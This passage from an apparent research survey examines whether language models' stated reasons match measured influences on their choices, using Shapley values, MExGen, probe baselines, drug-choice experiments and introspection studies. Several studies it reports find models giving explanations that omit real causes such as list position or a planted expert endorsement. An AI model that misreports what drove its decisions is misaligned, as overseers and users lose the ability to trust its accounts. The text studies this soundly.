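Calculating Shapley values exactly for $n$ factors requires $2^n$ versions of the prompt, which is 16 for four factors, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Removing one factor at a time requires only $n+1$. The exact calculation is therefore practical for a short list of attributes, but not for every sentence in a report. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) applies Shapley values in the easier setting of survey prompts, where the factors are categories such as demographic groups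 and the response is a single number.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that when a model's answers vary randomly, the Shapley values may not add up to the total effect if the model answers the same version again each time the formula needs it. They fix this by storing the first result for each version and reusing it. This guarantees the correct sum, but the stored result may be a fluke, and it affects every comparison that uses that version. Averaging several answers before storing the result reduces this risk.

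*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) describes MExGen, an IBM Research method that avoids most of the computation long texts would otherwise require. MExGen first splits the input into sentences, removes some of them, and records how much the output changes. It then splits only the most important sentences into phrases or words and repeats the process. It measures the change using the probability of the original output or, when the model returns only text, the similarity between the old and new outputs. For a decision between A and B, the experimenter can count the answers instead of measuring similarity.

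MExGen can calculate the scores in three ways. The simplest removes one unit at a time. C-LIME removes up to two or three units at once and fits a linear regression to the results. It typically uses 5 or 10 altered inputs per unit, so 40 units take 200 to 400 calls instead of the thousands that LIME uses by default. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by varying only a unit's close neighbours. This keeps the number of calls proportional to the length of the text, but misses joint effects between distant passages.

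The open-source ICX360 toolkit contains MExGen and two other methods, CELL and Token Highlighter. CELL looks for small changes to the prompt that would produce a contrasting response, which makes it closer to a counterfactual explanation. Token Highlighter scores words using gradients, so it needs access to the model's internals. MExGen and CELL only need to send prompts and read replies.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared MExGen with the models' own accounts. After a model summarised a news article, they showed it the summary and the article, with the article divided into numbered sentences and phrases, and asked it to list the units that had mattered most, in order. This is a top-k probe with k set to 30% of the units. They then removed text from the article in the order given by each method and measured how far the original summary's score fell. The table gives the area under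 the resulting curve for the first 20% of text removed, so a higher number means the method found more influential text.

| Model and articles | Measure of change | MExGen (C-LIME) | Model's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B, XSUM | probability | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Granite-3.3 8B, XSUM | text only | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| Granite-3.3 8B, CNN/Daily Mail | probability | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| Granite-3.3 8B, CNN/Daily Mail | text only | 11.9 | 8.9 |
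| DeepSeek-V3, XSUM | text only | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, CNN/Daily Mail | text only | 14.1 | 13.5 |

MExGen did better in every row. The larger DeepSeek-V3 came close on the CNN/Daily Mail articles, where its list and the simplest version of MExGen both scored 13.5.

The comparison favours MExGen in some respects. The test removes text and measures the change, and MExGen computes its scores the same way, with the same measure of change. The models had to name the "most important" units, but the prompt didn't define importance as the effect of removal. Without a random list as a baseline, the comparison can't show how much the models knew. The models were also writing summaries rather than choosing between options. The results are good evidence that systematic removal finds influential passages better than asking the model does, but they don't give an error rate for attribution probes.

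*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries a closed model once, then uses a smaller open model to estimate which parts of the prompt make that output likely. This saves many calls to the closed model, but it measures what influences the smaller one. If the result doesn't match the closed model's own account of its decision, the mismatch could reflect a difference between the two models.

Picov and Goru also found that removing several sentences at once agreed better with human annotators than removing one at a time. On questions with six to eight candidate sentences, they compared the sentences each method selected with those the annotators had marked as supporting the answer. The average overlap (shared sentences divided by all sentences on either list) was 0.45 for group removal and 0.21 for single removal. The group removal result used the best settings found in a search on the same questions.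 Pirenne and colleagues warn against confusing text that supports a correct answer with text that produced the model's answer. Agreement with annotators is evidence that a method finds supporting text, so it is weak support for using the method as a reference for which text produced the model's answer.

### When two references disagree

In a hypothetical example, a loan application contains three damaging sentences, about missed payments, an overdraft and a short time in the job. The model declines the application 10% of the time with none of these sentences, 80% with only the missed payments, 76% with only the overdraft, and 80% with both. The short time in the job always adds 10 points, so the model declines the full application 90% of the time.

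| Sentence | Fall in the chance of refusal when deleted alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 4 points | 37 points |
| Overdraft | 0 points | 33 points |
| Short time in job | 10 points | 10 points |

If the model answers "missed payments", its answer is wrong by the first column and right by the second. Both calculations are correct. Deleting one sentence measures its effect while everything else stays in place, so the remaining bad news compensates for the missing sentence. The Shapley value also counts cases where the other bad news is missing. A mismatch with only one reference therefore doesn't show that the model misreported its decision.

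Real data contain smaller conflicts of this kind. When Freedman and Toni fitted a model to Qwen3-14B's policy choices, compliance had slightly more weight than safety (22.3% against 21.6% of the total), but safety had the larger effect when they dropped or neutralised the attributes. Effectiveness ranked first under both methods. In MExGen's tests on XSUM articles, rankings based on output probabilities correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on text similarity, although the summaries and the method (C-LIME) were the same.

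When the factor a model states differs from the driver fitted by regression, edits can help show which is right. Freedman and Toni neutralised each in turn in 314 such decisions. The choice changed in 60% of cases when they neutralised the fitted driver and in 31% when they neutralised the stated factor. Some of these changes would have happened without an edit, but the difference suggests that the fitted driver was more often the better answer.

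A reasonable policy is to count a mismatch as the model's error only if the fitted contributions and the edits agree on the driver by a margin larger than the sampling error. The other mismatches are unresolved, and the experimenter should publish their number. The experimenter also has to apply the same filter to the matches to avoid bias. The score then describes only the clearer decisions, which are probably easier for the model to report on.

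### Scoring the answers

Top-1 agreement is the simplest score, but its chance level is often much higher than it looks. Naming one of four attributes at random would be right 25% of the time. A model can do better using only the profiles, without any information about how it made its decision, because only attributes on which the chosen drug is better can have driven the choice. In the example, two attributes favour drug A, so guessing between them is right half the time.

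This matters for the benchmark that Freedman and Toni built. They kept only pairs in which each option is better on at least one attribute. If the three levels are equally common, each option has exactly one advantage in 24% of such pairs, and a guesser who names the chosen option's advantage can't miss. Over all pairs, a guesser who picks at random among the chosen option's advantages would find the driver 59% of the time if the model always chose the option with more advantages, and 77% of the time if the number of advantages made no difference. Their overall agreement of 61% needs comparison with a guesser like this and not with 25%. (Defining the driver by the predicted choice lowers the guesser's score too.)

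Another baseline is to give the same answer every time. Suppose efficacy is the driver in 50% of decisions, safety in 30%, durability in 15% and adherence in 5%. Always answering "efficacy" scores 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement with the formula $(a-e)/(1-e)$, where $a$ is the observed agreement and $e$ is the agreement expected if the stated factors had no connection with the drivers. If a model names the four attributes in 60%, 30%, 5% and 5% of decisions, $e$ is 40%, so an agreement of 64% gives a kappa of 0.4. Kappa doesn't correct for what the model can infer from the profiles, so comparing its answers with those of a guesser or an outsider is still a stricter test.

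For a top-k probe, overlap at k is the number of factors that the stated and measured lists share, divided by k. Its chance level is k divided by the total number of factors, so two random lists of two factors out of four overlap by 50% on average. Picov and Goru divide by the number of distinct factors across both lists, which gives partial matches a lower score. Two lists of two that share one factor then score one third instead of one half.

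If the model ranks all the factors, Spearman's rank correlation compares its order with the measured one, giving equal weight to every position. With four factors, swapping the top two lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, and so does swapping the bottom two, although only the first mistake misidentifies the driver. A random order would also score at least 0.8 in 4 of the 24 possible cases, so a single correlation means little, and an average over many decisions is more informative.

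Measuring omission and false attribution requires a different reference, because a factor can influence a decision without being its main driver. For each decision, the experimenter first sorts the factors into those that influenced it and those that didn't. This requires a threshold, since no experiment can prove that an influence is exactly zero. With 100 answers per version and probabilities near 50%, effects below about 14 percentage points are within two standard errors of zero.

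Suppose the experimenter has checked 1,000 factors over many decisions and found that 100 had influence. When probed, the model names 40 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. Its omission rate is 60% and its false-attribution rate is 10%, but 90 of the 130 factors it named, or 69%, had no influence. Both ways of counting false attributions are legitimate, so a published rate should include its denominator.

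Ordinary accuracy is misleading when most factors have no influence. The probe above classifies 85% of the factors correctly, while a probe that never named anything would get 90%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of influential factors that the probe names and the share of other factors that it leaves out:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=1-\frac{\text{omission rate}+\text{false-attribution rate}}{2}$$

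This gives 65% for the first probe and 50% for the silent one.

The answer format still limits the score. If two of four factors influenced each decision, a model that always named one of those two would miss the other but make no false claims, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. Experimenters who compare a top-1 probe with one that asks for more factors should report the maximum score for each format, so that readers don't mistake omissions forced by the format for ignorance.

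## How often the named factor is the measured one

Freedman and Toni have come closest so far to directly testing a top-1 probe. The fitted regression predicted 80.4% of their models' choices correctly, so the choices followed a fairly regular pattern. But the models named the measured driver, the attribute that best explained that pattern, in only 61.0% of answers.

Both percentages cover 28,800 answers about drugs, public policy and software from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. Each model ran in a "thinking" setting, where it reasons before answering, and a "non-thinking" setting, where it reasons little or not at all. The table averages the results over the three themes.

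| Model and setting | Named attribute is the measured driver | Regression predicts the choice | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, non-thinking | 69.5% | 87.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini, thinking | 78.2% | 85.5% | 91% |
| GPT-5-nano, non-thinking | 47.8% | 82.6% | 58% |
| GPT-5-nano, thinking | 63.5% | 80.2% | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B, non-thinking | 60.3% | 83.4% | 72% |
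| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 69.0% | 81.5% | 85% |
| Ministral-3-14B, non-thinking | 56.3% | 77.1% | 73% |
| Ministral-3-14B, thinking | 43.6% | 65.3% | 67% |

### What a score of 61% means

The overall figure of 61.0% understates the models' accuracy in one respect, because it defines the driver by the choice the regression predicted rather than the choice the model made. The regression predicted 80.4% of choices correctly. If the models only named attributes that favoured the option they picked, every match came from one of these correctly predicted choices, and the models named the driver in 61.0 / 80.4 = 76% of them. The last column of the table applies the same correction to each setting. The corrected figures are upper estimates, because a model may sometimes have named an attribute on which its chosen option was worse.

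However, the fair baseline is the score of the earlier guesser, who picks at random among the chosen option's advantages, rather than 25%. That score depends on how often the models chose the option with more advantages, which we can estimate from another of Freedman and Toni's results. A rule that predicts the option with more advantages, or A if they tie, matched 63.4% of the choices. If the three attribute levels are equally common, the options tie in about 36% of pairs, where the rule should be right half the time. The models must then have chosen the option with more advantages in about 71% of the other pairs.

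With choices like these, the guesser would find the attribute behind the model's actual choice about 70% of the time. Under the stricter definition used for the models' 61.0%, the guesser can be right only when the regression also predicted the choice, which lowers the guesser's score to between 50% and 56%. The models score roughly 5 to 11 points higher than this guesser, who knows nothing about them. A guesser who also favoured two-step advantages over one-step ones would probably score closer to the models.

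Scores varied widely around the average. GPT-5-mini with thinking scored 78.2%, well above what this guesser could plausibly reach. GPT-5-nano without thinking scored 47.8%, which may be no better than the guesser. On software problems, it named the driver only 36.8% of the time.

Thinking raised the scores of GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B in every theme, possibly because a model that reasons first has already written down its grounds for choosing and can repeat them in the final line without any special insight into itself. Reasoning may also make the decision depend more on whichever attribute the model wrote about. Ministral-3-14B's scores fell with thinking in all three themes, but its thinking setting uses a separately trained version of the model. The regression also predicted that version's choices much less well, which accounts for part of the fall.

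Freedman and Toni also tested two models on plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, with six attributes such as threat reduction and service continuity. This time they defined the driver by the model's actual choice, so the first correction isn't needed. Without thinking, GPT-5-mini named the driver in 64.4% of answers and Qwen3-14B in 56.0%. Naming an attribute at random would score 17%, but a guesser who picks among the chosen plan's advantages would score between 41% and 59%, again if the levels are equally common. GPT-5-mini beats that guesser, but Qwen3-14B may not, even though the regression predicted 89.0% of its choices.

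### How much of the gap the format explains

To see how many mismatches were close calls, Freedman and Toni sorted the decisions by margin. The model named something other than the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest margins and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest.

This analysis also uses the factor that drove the actual choice. If disagreement falls steadily as the margin grows, the overall disagreement rate must lie between 19% and 34%, compared with the 39% implied by the main result. If 11% is the error rate that remains when the format is no obstacle, close calls could explain at most another 8 to 23 percentage points.

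Better agreement at large margins is what we would expect from a model that knows its reasons but has room to name only one. We would also expect it from a model that reads the profiles and guesses, since a large margin often means that the chosen option had just one advantage. A more direct test would count how often the named attribute was the second-largest contributor, because a top-2 probe could recover those cases. Freedman and Toni don't report this number, but it should be easy to calculate from their released data.

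Their less restrictive format, a score for every attribute, did no better (61.3%).

The errors also don't look random. Each test problem had twelve answers, and the most common choice matched the regression's prediction on 87.0% of problems, compared with 80.4% for single answers. The most common attribute matched the driver on only 57.2% (confidence interval 49% to 64%), so there is no sign of improvement over the 61.0% for single answers. Taking the most common answer didn't help in the hospital results either, where it left GPT-5-mini at 64.0% and Qwen3-14B at 51.0%. The models seem to name the same wrong attribute repeatedly, so asking more often won't fix the errors.

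The strongest evidence of real errors comes from the 314 mismatches in which Freedman and Toni edited the prompt. Deleting the measured driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while deleting the stated attribute changed it in 36.0%. Neutralising an attribute had much the same effect as deleting it. Both attributes were always on the list, so the model could have named the more influential one without giving a longer answer.

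The 36% probably includes some choices that would have changed anyway, since two answers to different versions of the same problem differed about 27% of the time with no attribute removed. Part of that variation comes from changing the order and the labels, so the 27% is only a rough guide to how often a choice would change by itself. Still, it suggests that many of the stated attributes had little effect. All 314 cases come from non-thinking settings (GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen3-14B on policy and Ministral-3-14B on software), and results might be better in the thinking settings.

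### Influences that the answers leave out

Every factor listed in the drug task is an acceptable reason for a choice. Models are worse at naming influences that nobody would offer as a reason, though most of the evidence for this comes from free-text explanations.

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, twelve models each made about 3,000 choices between five hotels, naming a hotel and then giving a reason in one or two sentences. The experimenters randomised seven attributes of each hotel and the order of the list. A guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of being chosen by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0. An environmental certificate raised it by 11.6 points and a large number of reviews by 8.3. Moving from first to last place in the list lowered it by 3.7 points, and belonging to a chain lowered it by 1.8. A note that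 the management replies to reviews made no detectable difference.

The experimenters used keywords to count mentions of each factor in about 35,000 reasons. The correlation between mentions and measured importance ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across the twelve models. With only eight factors to rank, two random orders would correlate at 0.59 or more about one time in fifteen. Anyone asked what matters in a hotel would also say rating and price, so the correlations show that the reasons are roughly right overall but not that they are based on how the models choose.

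For most of the models, leaving out list position would rarely make the answer to a top-1 probe wrong, because rating or price would usually be the right answer. But Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points, close to the average effect of a top rating, so position must often have been the largest influence on its choice. Yet the ceiling of 0.7% on mentions of position apparently applies to every model, including this one. The models also rarely mentioned the number of reviews, which is a good reason for choosing a hotel, so not every factor they left out was irrelevant or hard to defend.

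The audit compares one model's mentions of brand with brand's share of importance across all twelve models, which weakens the evidence that models mention brand too much. That model may have given brand more weight than the others did. The effect of brand also varied with the traveller in the prompt, disappearing for a business traveller and becoming clearly negative for a couple who cared about sustainability.

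In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) planted a much stronger influence. Models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence in which an unnamed expert endorses a particular wrong answer. Without the sentence, the models gave that wrong answer about 22% of the time. Adding it raised the rate by 68 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 65 for Qwen3-8B, 64 for Llama-3.2-3B and about 30 for Llama-3.2-1B.

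In a separate turn, each model was asked why it had chosen that answer, and its reply was prefilled with "Because". Three of the models credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and Qwen3-8B did so in 6.4%. Even the 6.4% is misleading, because the prompt presented the expert's answer as the model's own whether or not the model had followed it. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7% of the cases where it had resisted the advice and in only 3.1% of those where it had followed it.

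The rate of choosing the wrong answer rose from about 22% to between 86% and 90%, so at least three quarters of the answers that followed the expert would have been different without the sentence. At most 3.1% of the explanations for answers that followed the expert mentioned the sentence. Even if all of those explanations were for answers that the expert had changed, explanations for changed answers left out the cause more than 95% of the time.

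The format may account for some of this. Eftekharizadeh stopped each explanation after 48 tokens (a few dozen words). A search through all 8,464 explanations found eight mentions that the automatic count had missed, and seven of these had been cut off just before the word for the expert. Longer explanations might have mentioned the expert more often. Starting a reply with "Because" also encourages an argument for the answer, and "an expert said so" is a weak one. The three main models are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Eftekharizadeh switched off thinking in the two Qwen models.

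### What a closed list would change

A closed list could have made both omissions easy to correct if it included the missing factors, or unavoidable if it left them out. A list of only the seven hotel attributes would have excluded position, as the drug probe's list does.

Adding "position in the list" or "the expert's opinion" solves that problem but suggests an answer. The expert's sentence is still in the prompt when the model answers the probe, and any reader could see that it might have mattered. A model could pick "the expert's opinion" every time, even if it had no information about whether that opinion affected its decision. Similarly, the models in *The Self-Report Inversion* listed a planted number in nearly every reply when asked what could have biased them.

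To tell whether a model detected the expert's influence or only mentioned a sentence it could see, an experimenter needs cases in which the sentence was present but had no effect. Eftekharizadeh's design already includes such cases, because the models would have given some of the endorsed wrong answers anyway and resisted others. A model that can detect the influence should name the expert much more often when the sentence changed its answer than when it didn't. If the two rates are similar, the list only prompted the model to mention the sentence.

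The text of an explanation can't show whether the model had the information to explain itself more accurately, so Eftekharizadeh also examined the three main models' internal activations. It was easy to tell from the activations which answer the expert had endorsed, but that doesn't show that the models used this information when explaining themselves. In one test on Qwen3-1.7B, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the computation that produced the answer into the one that produced the explanation. This shifted the model's next-word probabilities by almost the same amount whether the copied activations came from a prompt with the original expert sentence (0.194) or from one whose expert sentence endorsed a different answer (0.189), so the shift came from the copying and had little to do with the expert.

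In another test, Eftekharizadeh edited the part of the activations that encoded the endorsed answer. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was about 0.3% of the effect of actually changing the expert's sentence. An edit built the same way from scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that small effect. Llama-3.2-1B passed one version of the test, but the real edit in that version was three to twelve times larger than the control edits. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments did not establish that the explanations draw on the cause of the answer. The explanations may still do so through a route these tests missed.

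### Comparisons with SHAP

Two studies of financial decisions compare what models say about each input with its SHAP values. Self-report looks worse in these studies than in the drug experiment, but they measure something different.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters estimate whether a company would go bankrupt, whether a borrower would repay a loan, and whether a finance worker's licence would lapse. They calculated SHAP values for 250 cases per task and noted whether higher values of each feature pushed the model's estimate up, down or neither. In separate prompts, they asked the model whether each feature's impact would be positive, negative or neutral.

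The two agreed on 37% of features across all models and tasks, or 41% when the prompt also asked for a short rationale. Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%. Model averages ranged from 25.0% for Qwen-2.5-7B without a rationale to 57.2% for Gemma-2-9B with one. Each task had only 12 to 20 features, so a difference of a few points between models means little.

AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models answered from associations with words such as "cash" and "profit" in the feature names. That is plausible, but the question's wording may matter as much. The prompt asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task" and didn't mention the model's own estimates. A model could therefore answer correctly that high profits make bankruptcy less likely, and still be marked wrong because it uses profits badly in its own predictions.

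The word "positive" is also easy to misread, even though the prompt specified which outcome was positive. In the bankruptcy task, the positive outcome was going bankrupt, so the expected answer for a feature that protects a company was "negative". A model that took "positive" to mean good for the company would get every direction wrong. Agreement on bankruptcy was 34% without rationales and 36% with them, while on loans, where the positive outcome was repayment, it rose from 42% to 52%. This difference is consistent with the model misreading "positive" but doesn't prove it, since the tasks differed in other ways too.

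The models were also poor at the tasks. Two of them ranked workers by the risk of losing their licence slightly worse than chance. SHAP can still describe what such a model responds to, but when the predictions are this weak, whatever drove the decision may be mostly noise.

The second study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), used loans from the American lender LendingClub. According to its abstract, self-explanations often fail to match the SHAP values. The detailed comparison covers only two features and three models, which is too few to estimate how often self-explanations fail, and one of the six cases is a clear mismatch. In all three models' self-explanations, a high ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely, but the SHAP values for Gemma-2-9B show high ratios pushing its prediction towards repayment.

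Both studies tested only whether a model can state the direction of its general tendencies, which should be easier than ranking them by size. The low scores are a reason to doubt these small models' answers about features in general. Neither study tested whether a model can name the factor that drove a decision it had just made, so the scores are not directly comparable to the 61%.

### Why a partly wrong answer can still help prediction

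Other researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that self-explanations pass this test. This is compatible with the results above, because an explanation can do badly on top-1 agreement and still improve predictions.

An answer can be informative even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose a model has chosen a drug that was better on both efficacy and safety, and an observer wants to predict which attribute it will favor when the two conflict. The choice fits either preference, so an observer who sees only the choice is right half the time. Suppose also that in 75% of cases the model names the attribute it weights more heavily, and that it follows the more heavily weighted attribute in 80% of conflicts. An observer who relies on the model's answer is then right in 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65%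 of cases, a gain of 15 percentage points even though a quarter of the answers are wrong.

An answer that names the wrong factor for one decision can help an observer predict the next decision better than the right answer would. In the worked drug example, efficacy contributed most to the choice, but safety had the larger weight, so a model that answers "safety" fails the top-1 test. Suppose the next decision is between one drug that is a step better on efficacy and another that is a step better on safety, with everything else equal. The contributions differ by 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 in favour of the safer drug, so the model picks it 60% of the time. An observer who heard "safety" will predict this choice correctly more often than one who heard "efficacy". A model can therefore do well on prediction tests by stating its general priorities, even when it fails to identify what mattered most in a particular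 case, which is what top-1 agreement measures.

The benefit depends on which follow-up cases the observer has to predict. An observer told that a model chose a hotel for its rating and price will predict its choices fairly well when those change, but will miss the effect of reordering the list. In the expert experiment, an observer who trusted the explanations would expect the model to give the same answer after the expert's sentence was removed. For answers that had followed the expert, that prediction would be wrong at least three quarters of the time, but a test that never varied the expert's sentence would not reveal these errors.

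The drug experiment gives a less extreme case. In the 314 mismatches, predicting that deleting the stated attribute would change the choice would have been right 36% of the time, against 59% for predictions based on the regression. This comparison covers only the cases in which the stated attribute and the regression disagree. When they agree, the probe gives the same answer as the regression on thousands of earlier choices, using only a few extra words.

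Prediction tests also need the outsider's guess as a baseline, because any sensible remark about drugs might help an observer as much as naming "efficacy" does. Here the outsider can be a different model that sees only the prompt and the choice and writes its own explanation of the decision.

Whether partial accuracy is enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. In Teofili and colleagues' record-matching method, naming the wrong factor mostly wastes a few queries. If a lender copies the model's answer into a rejection letter, no later step would catch the error.

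## Asking for scores, weights or counterfactuals instead

Instead of asking a model to name factors, an experimenter can ask it to give every factor a number, or to describe a change that would have led it to choose differently. Both kinds of answer include information that a short list leaves out, but they can also be wrong in more ways. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, scoring every attribute from 0 to 1 identified the measured driver no more often than naming one attribute did.

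### Numeric weights

In the drug example, a model with perfect self-knowledge could report its weights as efficacy 60, safety 100, durability 60 and adherence 40. Multiplying these by the steps between the two drugs gives +120, +100, −60 and −80. The reader can then see that efficacy drove the decision, safety came second, and durability and adherence counted against A. The reader can also use the same four weights to compare any other pair of drugs.

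Small errors in the numbers can change the conclusion. If the model reports 50 for efficacy instead of 60, efficacy and safety tie. Relative weights also don't show how firm the decision was. If all four true weights were twice as large, the model would report the same relative weights, but the chance of A would be 83% instead of 69%.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested such reports on preferences they had trained into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each making one kind of choice, such as Macbeth, who chose between condos. The options differed on five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices per character, without showing them the weights. A logistic regression on the models' new choices confirmed that they had largely adopted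 the preferences, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 between the fitted and intended weights.

They then showed the models pairs of options and asked them to rate how heavily they had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without stating a choice. They averaged ten replies per character and compared the averages with the fitted weights.

| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
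|---|---|---|
| New preferences, reports from the original model (control) | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| New preferences, reports from the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New preferences, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The experiments in the first three rows had strong controls. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense couldn't reveal his preferences. The original models, which hadn't been trained on his choices, could barely guess his preferences. Each choice and each report was made in a separate context, so the models couldn't work out the weights by rereading their choices. For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and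 tested them on the other half.

The last two rows matter more to someone running a probe, because they concern preferences that nobody had trained into the models. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal. The improvement shows that training in reporting carries over to choices outside the training data. But because these preferences weren't set by random weights, a model can score well through common sense, by both choosing and reporting what most people like. The experiment didn't include an outsider's guess as a baseline to check for this.

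Part of the improvement may also come from learning how to use the scale. The prompt didn't explain what a negative number meant, so a model whose choices depend heavily on noise might answer "80" because noise is important, while the regression gives −80 because more noise is worse. Examples of correct reports would teach the model this convention, and its scores would rise even if it had learned nothing new about its choices.

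A correlation of 0.71 still leaves many errors. If both sets of weights are roughly normally distributed, the chance that a report puts two randomly chosen attributes in the right order is $\tfrac12+\arcsin(r)/\pi$, where $r$ is the correlation. This is 75% for a correlation of 0.71 and 65% for 0.46. Both figures are for averages of ten replies, and a single reply would probably be less accurate.

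### Newer models

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first part of the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Plunkett worked on both studies, so the replication is not fully independent. Models of every size learned the characters' preferences about equally well, with correlations of around 0.9 between intended and fitted weights. Only the 32-billion model showed signs of reporting those preferences accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion models correlated negatively with their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation.

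In a better-tuned run of the 32-billion-parameter model, accurate reports appeared well after accurate choices. After 1,000 training steps, the fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but the reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at only about 0.25. By step 3,000, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training included no reports. The 0.83 is probably inflated, because Atkinson and colleagues chose this run's settings from 15 candidates partly for report accuracy.

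They also trained two sizes of Gemma 4. In some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version, the model made good choices and its reports correlated with those choices at 0.8 or more. In all other runs with good choices, the correlation was 0.3 or less. Accurate reporting alongside good choices therefore seems to require a fairly large model, but size doesn't guarantee it. A team that relies on reported weights should check them again whenever it retrains the model, because the choices can change before the reports do.

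### Whether accurate reports are introspection

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might have separately trained the models to choose small condos and to say that Macbeth likes small condos. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing, where training makes the report accurate but the report doesn't depend on the internal state it describes.

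Atkinson and colleagues looked for evidence of a shared cause inside the models. They built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices for the same character, one reporting its weights accurately and the other not. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to the choices and to the reports. The similarity between these two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean identical patterns. They then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

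This is evidence against complete bypassing, at least for simple preferences over five attributes. But the similarity is low and the two groups overlap, so the method can't be used to certify an individual model. Within one model, similarity correlated only weakly (0.20) with how accurately the model reported each character's preferences. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports happen to be true for the wrong reason.

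Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a higher standard for introspection. They require privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way the input alone can't explain. They also require the model to represent its own representations, which accurate answers alone can't establish. They credit *Self-Interpretability* with strong controls against guessing from the input, but note that the reports may reflect stored knowledge rather than monitoring of a decision as it happens.

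Morris and Plunkett consider one kind of experiment safe from bypassing, in which researchers add a concept directly to a model's activations and ask whether it detects the change. Singh and colleagues dispute how much success on this test shows. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and four open-weight models often reported an injection in those trials too. Models that succeed on the test may therefore be detecting something unusual without detecting that anyone altered their activations.

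Stored knowledge, if accurate, may be good enough for someone who needs a model's general priorities. It is less useful for explaining a single decision. If a model once picked drug A because A was listed first, a stored fact about how much it values efficacy wouldn't reveal that. *Self-Interpretability* doesn't test explanations of single decisions, because the models reported on choices they hadn't written down and the scoring used weights averaged over many choices.

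### Scores as coordinates

Experimenters can also alter the reported weights and see how the model responds. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, describe a method (the Local Attribution Mapping Probe) with three steps:

1. Ask the model to classify a text, give a probability for its answer, and list the factors behind it with a weight for each. Repeat this several times and have the model condense the factors into five.
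2. Raise or lower each weight by a small random percentage. Send back the text with the same factors and the altered weights, and ask for a new probability. Do this many times.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the probabilities from the altered weights.

The size of the alterations matters, because a straight line fits a curve only over a short distance, while very small alterations get lost in random variation. Chen and colleagues approximate the error as

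$$\text{error}(\delta)=\frac{\lVert H\rVert^2\delta^4}{36}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\delta^d}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest alteration, $H$ measures how sharply the probability curves, $\sigma^2$ is the random variation, $n$ is the number of queries and $d$ is the number of factors. The first term grows with $\delta$ and the second shrinks. Chen and colleagues calculate the value that minimises their sum and discard any larger alterations.

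Suppose the drug model reports its true weights (0.6, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4) and applies altered ones perfectly. Near a 69% chance of A, the regression coefficients would be about +0.43 for efficacy, +0.21 for safety, −0.21 for durability and −0.43 for adherence. Their ratio, 2 : 1 : −1 : −2, matches the number of steps by which the drugs differ on each factor, which is already visible in the profiles. To recover each factor's relative contribution to the decision, the coefficients must be multiplied by the original weights, so the results would be wrong if the model misreported those weights.

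LAMP therefore tests whether a model can apply stated weights consistently, not whether those weights drove its original answer. A model that picked A because of its position could still list four plausible factors, accept new weights for them and adjust its probability sensibly. The regression would fit well but omit position, because the model chose the factors. Chen and colleagues say they are not judging whether the explanations are faithful.

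In practice, the regressions explained only between 16% and 42% of the variation in the probabilities across four models and three tasks (classifying film reviews, harmless prompts that look harmful, and hate speech). Chen and colleagues attribute this modest fit partly to confident answers, whose probabilities can't change much. In the drug example, a small change in the weights would shift a probability of 99% only about a twentieth as far as one of 69%.

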